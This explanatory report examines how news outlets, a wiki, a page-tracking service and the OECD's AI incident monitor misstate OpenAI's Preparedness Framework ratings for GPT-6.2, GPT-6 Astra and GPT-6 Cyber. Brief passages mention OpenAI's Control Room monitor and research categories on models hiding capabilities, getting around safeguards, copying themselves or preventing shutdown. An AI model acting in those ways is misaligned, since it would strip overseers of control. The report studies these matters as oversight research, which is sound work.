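The first two of the five tests are initial tests, and the other three are a second stage. thezvi calls the NanoGPT result "a huge jump". He doubts that the five tests give a complete picture, but thinks they are good enough together with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally.

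On some broader measures, Astra and Sol are much closer than their ratings suggest. thezvi notes only a very small gap on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, although other tests showed substantial differences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. So Sol's lower rating for self-improvement does not mean that it is much weaker in general or contributes little to AI research.

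In cybersecurity, the scores fit the shared rating better. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports results from a test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 50.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, which has the same Critical rating, succeeded in only 31.5 per cent.

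Customers did not get all of this additional ability, because OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on high-risk requests. It acknowledged that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. According to thezvi, OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer refusals, under the name Daybreak Red, only to a smaller group with separate approval. A reader who knew only that the rating was still Critical would miss both the increase in ability and the reduction in what most customers can get.

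The High rating for self-improvement mainly affects how OpenAI uses the model internally. Infobae reports that before OpenAI expanded the model's internal use in Codex, it evaluated the model's behaviour and isolated its research environments more strictly. OpenAI also created Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' activity and can stop their work.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) correctly stated the difference between Astra and Sol the day after the launch. Infobae also applied the self-improvement rating only to Astra. The confusion started a week later, when OpenAI released a third version.

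### The ChatGPT version of 23 November

On 23 November, OpenAI began offering a model called simply "GPT-6.2" in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The Polish technology site Geekweek quotes OpenAI as saying that this version reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. Geekweek adds in its own words that the model also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

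This is hard to reconcile with other outlets' reports about the model. The Japanese site Mynavi News describes it as a version of GPT-6.2 Sol that OpenAI optimised for everyday conversation. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускает GPT-6.2* gives the same account, citing OpenAI's support pages, and KultureGeek's *GPT-6.2 devient disponible dans ChatGPT après Work et Codex* also attributes it to OpenAI. These three reports probably share one origin, so they don't independently confirm each other, but OpenAI is the best authority on which model it used.

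| Version | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT, 23 November | Critical | High | High according to Geekweek, but probably below High |

Geekweek's report is more likely to be wrong than the comparison with Sol. OpenAI determined on 17 November that Sol does not reach High for self-improvement, and adapting a model for casual conversation is unlikely to make it better at AI research. The name is also ambiguous. "GPT-6.2" can mean the whole family or the chat model, so a journalist who had read that "GPT-6.2" was High for self-improvement could easily have applied Astra's rating to the wrong model.

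OpenAI could still have rated the chat version differently, because each version gets its own assessment and further training can have unexpected effects. Geekweek may also have been paraphrasing a sentence from OpenAI that it did not quote. OpenAI's card for the 23 November version can settle the matter. The two ratings in the quotation are more reliable because OpenAI's words support them directly.

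### How the scales have changed

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025.

| | 2023 framework | April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
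| Documents that support a decision | Preparedness Scorecard | Capabilities Report and, where needed, Safeguards Report |

The 2023 scorecard gave one risk level before safeguards and another after them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the scorecard became the Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, while new Safeguards Reports cover protections separately. A "medium" in an old news story could therefore mean the risk remaining after safeguards, which the current scale does not measure.

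Removing persuasion had a more visible effect. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. Later models have no persuasion rating. This means only that OpenAI stopped rating the ability under its framework, and readers can't infer from it whether the models have become better or worse at persuading people.

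OpenAI also stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium". A good argument for the simpler scale is that both remaining levels trigger specific safeguards and readers have fewer labels to learn. But a model can improve a great deal below High without any change in its rating, so a missing "medium" in 2026 is not a sign that the risk has fallen since 2024.

At the same time, OpenAI added research categories for abilities it wanted to study further. According to Axios, these include a model's ability to hide its capabilities, get around safeguards, copy itself or prevent people from shutting it down.

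In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks. He also warned readers not to rely on Appendix A, the framework's list of changes, because it was incomplete. If he is right, readers can reliably find out what changed only by comparing the old and new frameworks, which few journalists have time to do.

OpenAI has kept the April 2025 categories so far, but some of its procedures have changed. In its 18 November post, OpenAI describes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI also writes that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A High rating from 2025 and one from late 2026 may therefore use the same definition but lead to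 different precautions.

The next rating change may be in biology. thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it is developing four scenarios for a more detailed analysis of the threats, as it begins to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology. This does not mean that GPT-6.2 has reached the threshold.

Anthropic also revises its thresholds. Its newer wording on novel biological weapons focuses only on replacing scarce experts, so the same ability might count under a broader definition but not under this one. This affects any comparison between Claude models assessed before and after the change, so readers need to know the policy version as well as the rating.

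### Outdated descriptions of the scales

Summaries of a framework often stay in use after the developer has replaced it. An entry in Longterm Wiki describes OpenAI's April 2025 page, but lists the risk categories as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; model autonomy; and "societal disruption". Societal disruption was not a category in either version, and the other three come from the 2023 framework. The entry omits AI self-improvement, so a reader could not use it to understand the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

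The entry also wrongly states that models with a "critical" rating cannot be deployed, which would mean OpenAI broke its own rules by releasing Astra. The April 2025 framework allows a Critical model to be released with sufficient safeguards, so the dispute is over whether Astra's safeguards are sufficient.

The wiki had the information it needed to avoid these mistakes. It fetched a copy of OpenAI's page in March 2026, almost a year after the framework changed, and the entry includes a preview of that copy. But nobody had corrected the summary above the preview. Six other pages on the wiki cite the entry, so its errors could spread.

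Even careful writers can use an outdated scale by mistake. In his review of GPT-6.2, thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a "higher fifth level" above Critical in cybersecurity. This would be the third level under the April 2025 framework, but he seems to be counting the "low" and "medium" levels that OpenAI dropped more than a year and a half before his review. The mistake does not affect his argument, but a reader who took the number literally would think that OpenAI's scale still has four levels.

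Fortune avoided this problem in its July article by explaining that High is the lower of two levels. This short explanation also prevents readers from assuming that High is the top of the scale.

### Services that track changes

Some services try to catch revisions automatically. ConductAtlas, for example, saves dated copies of web pages and compares them sentence by sentence, marking each one as added, removed or modified. It then writes a short summary and assigns a severity. Each copy has a digital fingerprint, a string of characters that would change if somebody altered the text.

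A service like ConductAtlas can easily record a revision when nothing about a model has changed. It reported updates to OpenAI's GPT-5 card on 2, 5, 7 and 9 September 2026, but the rating was the same throughout. OpenAI had changed the links to other articles at the bottom of the page and, in the last case, a heading as well.

The count of modified sentences is especially misleading. On the GPT-5 page, the last sentence before the links explains OpenAI's precautionary rating in biology. No full stop separates the page's closing labels from the links, so the software treats all of it as one long sentence. When OpenAI replaced some links on 7 September, ConductAtlas counted the sentence about the rating as modified. ConductAtlas correctly explained in its summary that the safety assessment had not changed, but a database that imported only the counts would have recorded an edit to the rating.

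The summaries also contain mistakes. On 4 September, ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed a link to its article about the Hugging Face incident from the GPT-5.5 page. The saved text shows that the link had only moved into a different "sentence". Three days later, ConductAtlas again reported that the link had been removed. This error is more serious than a wrong count because the first summary described OpenAI as removing references to past security incidents when it had not yet done so. The links also appear to be a rolling list of recent articles, so even the real removal was probably not an attempt to conceal the incident.

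ConductAtlas rated the second of these changes, which was to a list of links, low in severity and neutral for users. But it also listed "all users", AI developers and business customers as affected, so someone who filtered the site by affected group would have received an alert about it.

The largest gap is in which pages the service monitors. The GPT-5.5 page it archives contains only about ten sentences and a link to the full system card. In September, OpenAI corrected scores and explanations inside Astra's system card. A service that monitors only the introductory page would miss such corrections unless OpenAI also mentioned them there, as it did for GPT-5.5 in April.

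The saved copies are still more reliable than the summaries because they preserve the exact text of a page on a known date. A reader can use them to find that the Hugging Face link had not disappeared on 4 September. A similar pair of copies of the GPT-6.2 card from 17 November would show exactly how OpenAI softened its passage on AI self-improvement.

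## How do news reports alter a rating?

A journalist can quote a developer accurately and still leave readers with the wrong rating. In three cases between December 2025 and November 2026, small changes in wording misstated a rating. Writers left out "could", wrote "risk" where OpenAI had written "capability", or attributed one model's rating to another. Other outlets covered the same announcements without these mistakes. These cases were selected, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how common each is.

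### December 2025: OpenAI plans for High models

The first case began on 10 December 2025, when OpenAI published the post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. The company wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cybersecurity capability. This describes how OpenAI prepares for models it has not finished. It does not give any of them a rating, even a precautionary one, because a precautionary rating applies to a particular model.

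OpenAI justified the plan with results from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November.

OpenAI gave the announcement to Axios first. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* quotes OpenAI's sentence in full, but its headline and opening paragraph both add "likely" to what OpenAI wrote. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a short item for Bloomberg, kept the idea of planning in the headline. The headline of Babu's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk*, a wire report that Claims Journal republished, omits it.

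Other headlines that included the rating were Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats* and Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says new models could present a ‘high’ cyber risk* (2025). SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* left the rating out of their headlines.

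| Outlet | Date in 2025 | Headline | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 10 December | New models "likely pose" high risk | Quotes OpenAI's sentence, but also has "likely" | Adds a probability and turns ability into risk |
| Coulton, Bloomberg | 10 December | "Planning as Though" new models "Can Pose" high risk | OpenAI "is assuming" that they can | Keeps the planning but turns ability into risk |
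| Babu, wire report | December | New models "Pose" high risk | The models "might" develop attacks or assist with them | Headline states a possibility as fact; text restores the doubt |
| Security Boulevard | December | "High Cybersecurity Risk" of future models | The models will "probably ratchet up" risks | Never explains that High is a defined level |
| ABP Live | December | Next models "Could Create" high threats | The models could have "very high levels" of ability | Keeps the possibility but treats High as an ordinary adjective |
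| SC Media | December | No rating | OpenAI will treat models "as though they could reach" High | Accurate |
| Infosecurity Magazine | December | No rating | Some models "may reach" High | Accurate, apart from a quoted executive |
| Cyber Daily | 16 December | New models "could present" a high risk | The models could reach "greater levels" of ability | Keeps the possibility but loses the defined level |

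Six of these eight headlines describe a risk or a threat as high, although OpenAI's sentence is about a capability. Five of the six put "high" in quotation marks. OpenAI did use that word, but the headline writers added "risk" or "threat", and most readers would assume that OpenAI had called the risk high.

The level name "High" is also confusing because it looks like a description. Axios called it the second-highest level, which is true but suggests there are others below it. Axios also wrote, mistakenly, that models at the Critical level are unsafe to release publicly, and Longterm Wiki's entry on the framework contains much the same mistake.

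OpenAI caused some of the confusion about what High means. In its framework, a High model removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating them. In the December post, OpenAI described a model that can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. SC Media used the framework's definition, while TechInformed, a business technology site, used the post's. Both reported OpenAI faithfully, but a reader who compared them might think they were describing different levels. Security Boulevard strengthened the post's version by writing that the attacks would work against "even the best-defended systems", which sounds more like OpenAI's definition of Critical.

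The word "likely" then spread beyond Axios. GRC Report's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance* says OpenAI considers its models "likely to reach" high levels of risk, and mentions that OpenAI had shared its report with Axios first. In Infosecurity Magazine, the head of a security company refers to OpenAI's warning that new models "pose 'high' cybersecurity risks". His wording closely matches the headline on Babu's report, so he was probably responding to news coverage rather than OpenAI's post. A journalist can therefore summarise a post correctly but still repeat someone else's mistake in a quotation.

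The forecast "likely" was Axios' own, but the headline attributed it to OpenAI. It was a sensible forecast, since OpenAI expected its models to keep improving and the scores had nearly tripled in three months. By March 2026, OpenAI had a general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, according to its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

The articles also contained reassurances that were not in the headlines. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that a defended organisation would easily catch the brute-force attacks he described, in which a model keeps trying for a long time. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, warned in SC Media against overhyping threats that organisations with good security could still handle.

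TechInformed distinguished capability from risk. It reported that the models could reach High levels of capability, and that this raised the risk that they would help attackers.

### August 2026: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical

OpenAI's statement about Astra on 7 August 2026 was harder to report because the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity but had not yet determined whether Astra had it. It made that determination on 1 September.

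The Indian outlet ETV Bharat explained this well a day after the statement. It reported in *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI was no longer confident that the model was below its highest category. Tarre (2026) also made clear in SecurityBrief Asia's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that the question was still open, as Help Net Security had on 10 August.

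Two other articles mentioned the statement only as background. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) is about GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved security specialists. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* covers Astra's release in September.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Headline | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
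| ETV Bharat | 8 August | "Possibly 'Critical'" | A warning, without a final verdict | Accurate |
| Axios | 10 August | Does not mention Astra | Astra "reached critical hacking abilities" | States a possibility as fact |
| Tarre, SecurityBrief Asia | 11 August | Astra "may hit" the threshold | OpenAI has not "definitively classified" it | Accurate |
| TechRadar | September | Astra is good at "cracking cybersecurity" | A month earlier, OpenAI paused work because of "critical" capabilities | Right about September, wrong about August |

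In this small group, the journalists who wrote about the statement itself reported it accurately, and the errors came from those who mentioned it in passing. A reporter covering another model has perhaps one clause for Astra, and "reached" needs much less explanation than "cannot rule out".

Axios repeated the error further down by writing that GPT-5.6-Cyber, "unlike Astra", had only reached High. It also reported that OpenAI had said it was delaying Astra's release. In its post of 7 August, OpenAI announced a pause in some internal work. The pause may well have delayed the release, but OpenAI did not mention a delay in the post.

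TechRadar's mistake is harder to notice because Astra had been rated Critical by the time the article appeared. The article dates the finding almost a month too early. Readers could think OpenAI had known since early August that the model was Critical, when the company had spent those weeks trying to find out. They need the correct date to judge whether OpenAI acted quickly enough.

Readers can also get the wrong date from a report that contains no error. OpenAI reached its conclusion on 6 August and announced it on 7 August, but neither ETV Bharat nor Tarre gives the date of the announcement. A timeline based on the articles' dates would put the event on 8 or 11 August. In December the gap would have been six days, because Cyber Daily published its article that long after OpenAI's post and dated the post only to "earlier this month".

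Even the accurate reports changed some details. OpenAI's definition of Critical contains two alternatives, either of which is enough, but ETV Bharat combined them into one list of four abilities, so a reader might conclude that a model needs all four. Tarre wrote that earlier models were at the High threshold for "frontier cyber risks", where OpenAI had written "capabilities". Neither change affects the main point, that OpenAI had not yet decided.

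### November 2026: GPT-6 Cyber and its predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on 5 November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) calls it a version of GPT-6 Astra and reports that OpenAI classifies it as Critical in cybersecurity.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, since replaced, was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment of Sol as High and below Critical. SecurityBrief UK reported the same rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

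The Indian magazine Business Today instead gave the High rating to GPT-6 Cyber itself. This differs from the accounts in The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The Romanian site Playtech reported the rating correctly but used a much more alarming headline, *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos*.

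| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Today | November | OpenAI "upgraded" GPT-6 Cyber's "risk rating" from High to Critical | Gives the new model its predecessor's rating and turns ability into risk |
| The Indian Express | November | OpenAI "raised" its classification for GPT-6 Cyber to Critical, from High "for GPT-5.6 Cyber" | Correct but easy to misread |
| International Business Times | November | Critical, "up from 'High' for its predecessor" | Accurate |
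| ETV Bharat | 6 November | Critical, "compared with" High for GPT-5.6 Cyber | Accurate |
| Help Net Security | 6 November | The company "classifies" the model as Critical | Accurate |
| Playtech | November | Headline: an AI so dangerous that OpenAI gave it the maximum level of risk. Text: Critical for cybersecurity capabilities | Headline turns ability into risk; text accurate |

The headlines from The Indian Express and International Business Times give the rating correctly. Those from Help Net Security and ETV Bharat do not mention it.

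Business Today's report implies that OpenAI first rated GPT-6 Cyber High and then changed its mind, which is unlikely. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical in September, and further training to find security flaws is very unlikely to have made Astra worse at finding them. OpenAI's list of safety documents includes a separate system card for GPT-6 Cyber, where readers can check whether the model ever had a lower rating.

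The sentence in The Indian Express suggests how the mistake could have happened. Only its last three words, "for GPT-5.6 Cyber", show which model was rated High, and cutting them to save space would produce almost exactly what Business Today published. International Business Times avoided the problem by using the word "predecessor".

GPT-6 Cyber has a higher rating than GPT-5.6-Cyber but the same rating as Astra, the model it is based on. An article that compares it only with GPT-5.6-Cyber is accurate, but readers could think that OpenAI first reached Critical in November.

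ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, a test of attacking specified flaws in remote systems, compared with 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It found 40.3 per cent of the flaws in a test on websites, compared with 32 per cent for Astra. OpenAI describes the ExploitGym gain of 16.4 percentage points as a 51 per cent relative improvement, which sounds much larger.

Playtech's article is less alarming than its headline. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Playtech explains that the attacks worked under controlled conditions and give full control to someone who already has limited access to the machine. It adds that this does not mean the model could automatically take over any Linux computer.

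The reports also disagree about which model did some of the work. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, ran tests in a mock power plant and reported two previously unknown flaws. ETV Bharat credits GPT-6 Cyber with finding them. Help Net Security refers only to "Daybreak Red models", a group that also includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, and quotes Dragos on "a frontier model". ETV Bharat may have had better information, or it may have applied the finding to the model it was writing about, as Geekweek seems to have done with GPT-6.2.

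### Five kinds of error

The three cases, together with coverage of GPT-6.2 later in November, contain at least five kinds of error:

- A possibility becomes a fact, as in Axios' sentence about Astra. Readers then think that the developer has finished its assessment.
- An ability becomes a risk, as in most of the December headlines. Readers then think that the developer expects harm, when it has described only what a model could do.
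- A successor's rating becomes an upgrade, as in Business Today's account of GPT-6 Cyber. Readers then think that the developer has revised its view of one model.
- A date shifts, as in TechRadar's account of August. Readers then misjudge what the developer knew and when.
- A result without safeguards becomes a description of what customers get. Readers then think that anyone with a subscription can do what the model did in a test.

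One phrase can contain several of these errors. The headline on Babu's report describes models that "pose" a high risk, which presents a possibility as fact and an ability as a risk.

Describing an ability as a risk seems the most forgivable of the five changes. Developers rate dangerous abilities because of the harm they could cause, and OpenAI's scale used levels of risk until April 2025. Stating a possibility as fact is more serious because it hides whether the developer has made a determination, which triggers the strictest commitments in OpenAI's framework. Errors can also spread beyond the press, since incident monitors use news articles as sources for entries such as the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

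Confusing a test without safeguards with the product that customers buy may matter most to people who have to make decisions about security.

### What PYMNTS told banks about GPT-6.2

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, the payments and finance news site PYMNTS reminded readers that two weeks earlier OpenAI had let only vetted security teams use its most capable cybersecurity model. PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI had now put models with "comparable capabilities" on open sale. It told banks to assume that attackers have the same tools as defenders, and described the new model as available to "anyone probing its customer portal".

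This combines a claim about what the models can do with a claim about what customers can get from them.

The claim that the models are "comparable" in ability is plausible, but only a direct comparison would confirm it. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber and both GPT-6.2 models Critical, but models with the same rating can differ in ability, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra do. The claim is plausible because GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra both improved on GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Cyber better than GPT-6 Astra at most cybersecurity tasks, even counting only tasks that GPT-6 Astra had not refused.

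The claim about customers is much weaker. Results from Axios and ETV Bharat show that the same rating can cover versions that refuse nearly everything and others that refuse very little.

| Model | Who could use this version | Rating in cybersecurity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary customers | High | Answered 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | High | Answered 2% of such requests |
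| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Customers with Daybreak Red access | High | Answered 95% of such requests |
| GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Critical | Refused every task in RemoteExploitBench |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers with Daybreak Red access | Critical | Completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench |

Business Today explains that RemoteExploitBench tests attacks on business software, including the programming platform GitLab and the database PostgreSQL. Even approved defenders got no help from Astra with these attacks. OpenAI then tightened the default restrictions for GPT-6.2, so an ordinary subscriber probing a bank's website would probably have got less help from it than from the old model.

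PYMNTS also presented the open sale of such a model as new, but OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra, which had the same Critical rating, in September. If the rating alone showed what attackers could do with an ordinary account, banks would have faced the same problem more than two months earlier.

The advice to "assume that attackers have these tools" is still sensible for a bank's planning, because some attackers may find a way past the safeguards. In OpenAI's own test, Astra did not refuse every request designed to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, and a real attacker can try many times. But the advice does not mean that OpenAI is selling those tools to everyone.

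Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a model that refuses a task can't do it. The number of requests a model answers is a poor guide to its skill. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* includes a test in which models had to turn flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into full attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue performed best in the standard setting, although OpenAI designed GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

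Developers usually discuss capabilities and safeguards separately. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, for example, covers cybersecurity capabilities and safeguards in different chapters, so a journalist who reads only about capabilities could easily miss what ordinary customers get with safeguards in place.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench without the safeguards of the released product. It adds that the released version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code but, according to OpenAI, refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack.

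However, the same article gets a technical term wrong. OpenAI reported that Astra had achieved "unsandboxed code execution" in a browser, which means that its attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The Indian Express explained this as running code without first testing it in a separate environment. Its readers could think that somebody had skipped a precaution and not realize that the model had overcome the browser's protection.

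### Are short headlines and unclear sources to blame?

Journalists can fairly point out that a headline has room for only a few words. "Capability" is a dull word for general readers, while "risk" lets them see immediately why a story matters. A reporter may also have no control over the headline, which could be why Babu's text is more careful than its headline.

But the examples suggest that limited space in headlines doesn't justify dropping a "may". Tarre's accurate headline about Astra has eight words, as many as the headline on Babu's report. Coulton's includes "Planning as Though" and has only 11. Limited space also can't explain the mistakes that Axios, Business Today and TechRadar made in the text of their articles, where there was room for another clause.

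The other defence, that developers write confusing announcements, has some merit for OpenAI's December post. OpenAI qualified one clause three times, saying it was "planning" "as though" a model "could" reach High, and few people would repeat all three qualifications. It also defined High differently than in its framework. Still, nothing in the post made it necessary to replace "capability" with "risk".

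The defence is stronger for August. The title of OpenAI's post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, reads as if those capabilities had arrived. In the text, OpenAI said it had assessed previous models at "the High (rather than Critical) threshold", which a hurried reader could naturally take to mean that Astra was different. OpenAI's post of 18 August was no clearer, because it combined "determined" with "may".

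ETV Bharat, Tarre and Help Net Security all interpreted the August statement correctly, so careful reporters could understand it. But OpenAI must have known that many people would see only the title. "Astra may have critical cyber capabilities" would have been a shorter and more accurate title.

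## How do incident monitors record ratings?

Incident monitors get most of their information from news reports, so an error in a headline can end up in a database that governments and researchers use for years. The OECD's monitor, which is largely automatic, records capability ratings as "AI hazards" but can leave out the rating itself. The AI Incident Database, which people edit, records events and generally doesn't include a rating unless something went wrong.

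### How the OECD's monitor works

The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a body of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy. It built its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to give them evidence about the harm that AI causes or might cause. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the current process, which dates from November 2024 and runs daily:

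1. Event Registry, a service that works through more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem to have nothing to do with harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using Event Registry's summary of each.
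3. The same models then classify the individual articles. If most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event takes theirs.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the OECD selects by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the monitor gets a new entry.

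No step requires a person to check the finished entry. The monitor marks the summary as "AI generated", along with a short explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard.

The summary is based on three popular news articles, so it can repeat a mistake made by a widely read outlet. There is no obvious way for a system card to be included, since it isn't a news article. The language models probably can't fill this gap from their training data. OpenAI released all three models before it published its current framework in April 2025, so their training data is unlikely to include the current meanings of High and Critical. The models depend on journalists to explain these terms, which many did not do in December 2025.

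The OECD discloses many of the limits of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The front page calls it an "automated media discourse monitor" and labels it a beta version. A notice on each entry warns readers not to report its contents as the official views of the OECD or its member countries, so a journalist who wrote that "the OECD considers Astra a hazard" would be ignoring the notice. The OECD also warns that it does not verify what outside news outlets report, but this warning does not cover errors the monitor itself introduces when o3-mini misstates an accurate article.

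### Why a rating counts as a hazard

The definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which the OECD published after about two years of discussion among experts and national delegations. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

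- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the harm has not happened and the system "could plausibly lead" to it.

A capability rating fits the definition of a hazard quite well, even though it harms nobody, because the word "circumstance" covers things that are not ordinary events. Perset and Aranda add that AI-related risks count as hazards if they could lead to incidents, and that a hazard can be a model, its design, its training or the setting in which it operates. A model that OpenAI rated High or Critical, and so capable of contributing to severe harm, should presumably count.

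The drawback is that many other things also count as hazards. Of 17 entries from 26 and 27 November 2026, ten were hazards, and six of those were only warnings or forecasts. They included a speech by the Pope about AI in warfare, a bank's estimate that AI could displace 24 million jobs and one researcher's prediction of catastrophe by 2027. Perset and Aranda explain that risk depends on the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. But the test for a hazard is only whether harm is plausible, so a rating based on weeks of tests gets the same label as an opinion.

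Safeguards make little difference to the label either. The monitor's software classified an Indian Express article about OpenAI's December 2025 warning as describing a hazard, and wrote that the company's planned protections "do not negate the plausible future harm". This is a fair reading of the definition, but it means that a hazard entry reflects what a model might do and gives almost no information about how much risk remains once protections are in place, even when its title contains the word "risk".

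The monitor probably also omits reassuring ratings, because they describe no plausible harm. For example, OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

The software also uses the label "Complementary Information" for updates on past events and responses to them. The OECD's description of its method lists only incidents, hazards and unrelated events, so it is unclear how an article gets this label or what happens to an event if most of its articles have it.

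### Four entries on OpenAI's announcements

Four OECD entries show how it records particular statements. The entry for December 2025 is titled *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*. The OECD recorded the statement of 7 August 2026 as *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks*. Its entry for 3 September, on the model's release, is titled *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns*, and the entry four days later is titled *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks*.

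| Entry | Class | The monitor's summary | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Hazard | Upcoming models "could pose significant cybersecurity risks" | Planning as though each new model could reach High; no rating of any model |
| 7 August 2026 | Hazard | OpenAI "has paused development" of Astra, which may be able to exploit unknown flaws by itself | Cannot rule out Critical; some internal activities paused |
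| 3 September 2026 | Hazard | Astra can hack "well-protected systems", and OpenAI is limiting access at first | Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 7 September 2026 | Incident | Astra has autonomous offensive abilities and allegedly cited earlier mathematical research too little | Unchanged since 1 September |

The monitor recorded the class "hazard" each time as OpenAI moved from a plan to a "cannot rule out" statement and then to a determination between December and early September. The class later changed to "incident", although OpenAI had not changed the rating.

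The December entry lists 37 articles, 30 of them in English, five in Spanish and two in Japanese. None is OpenAI's own post. Six carry almost exactly the headline of Babu's wire report, which left out the idea of planning. The software counts each copy as a separate article in its majority vote, so a widely copied wire story can outweigh several independent reports. That made no difference here, because 36 of the 37 articles received the hazard label.

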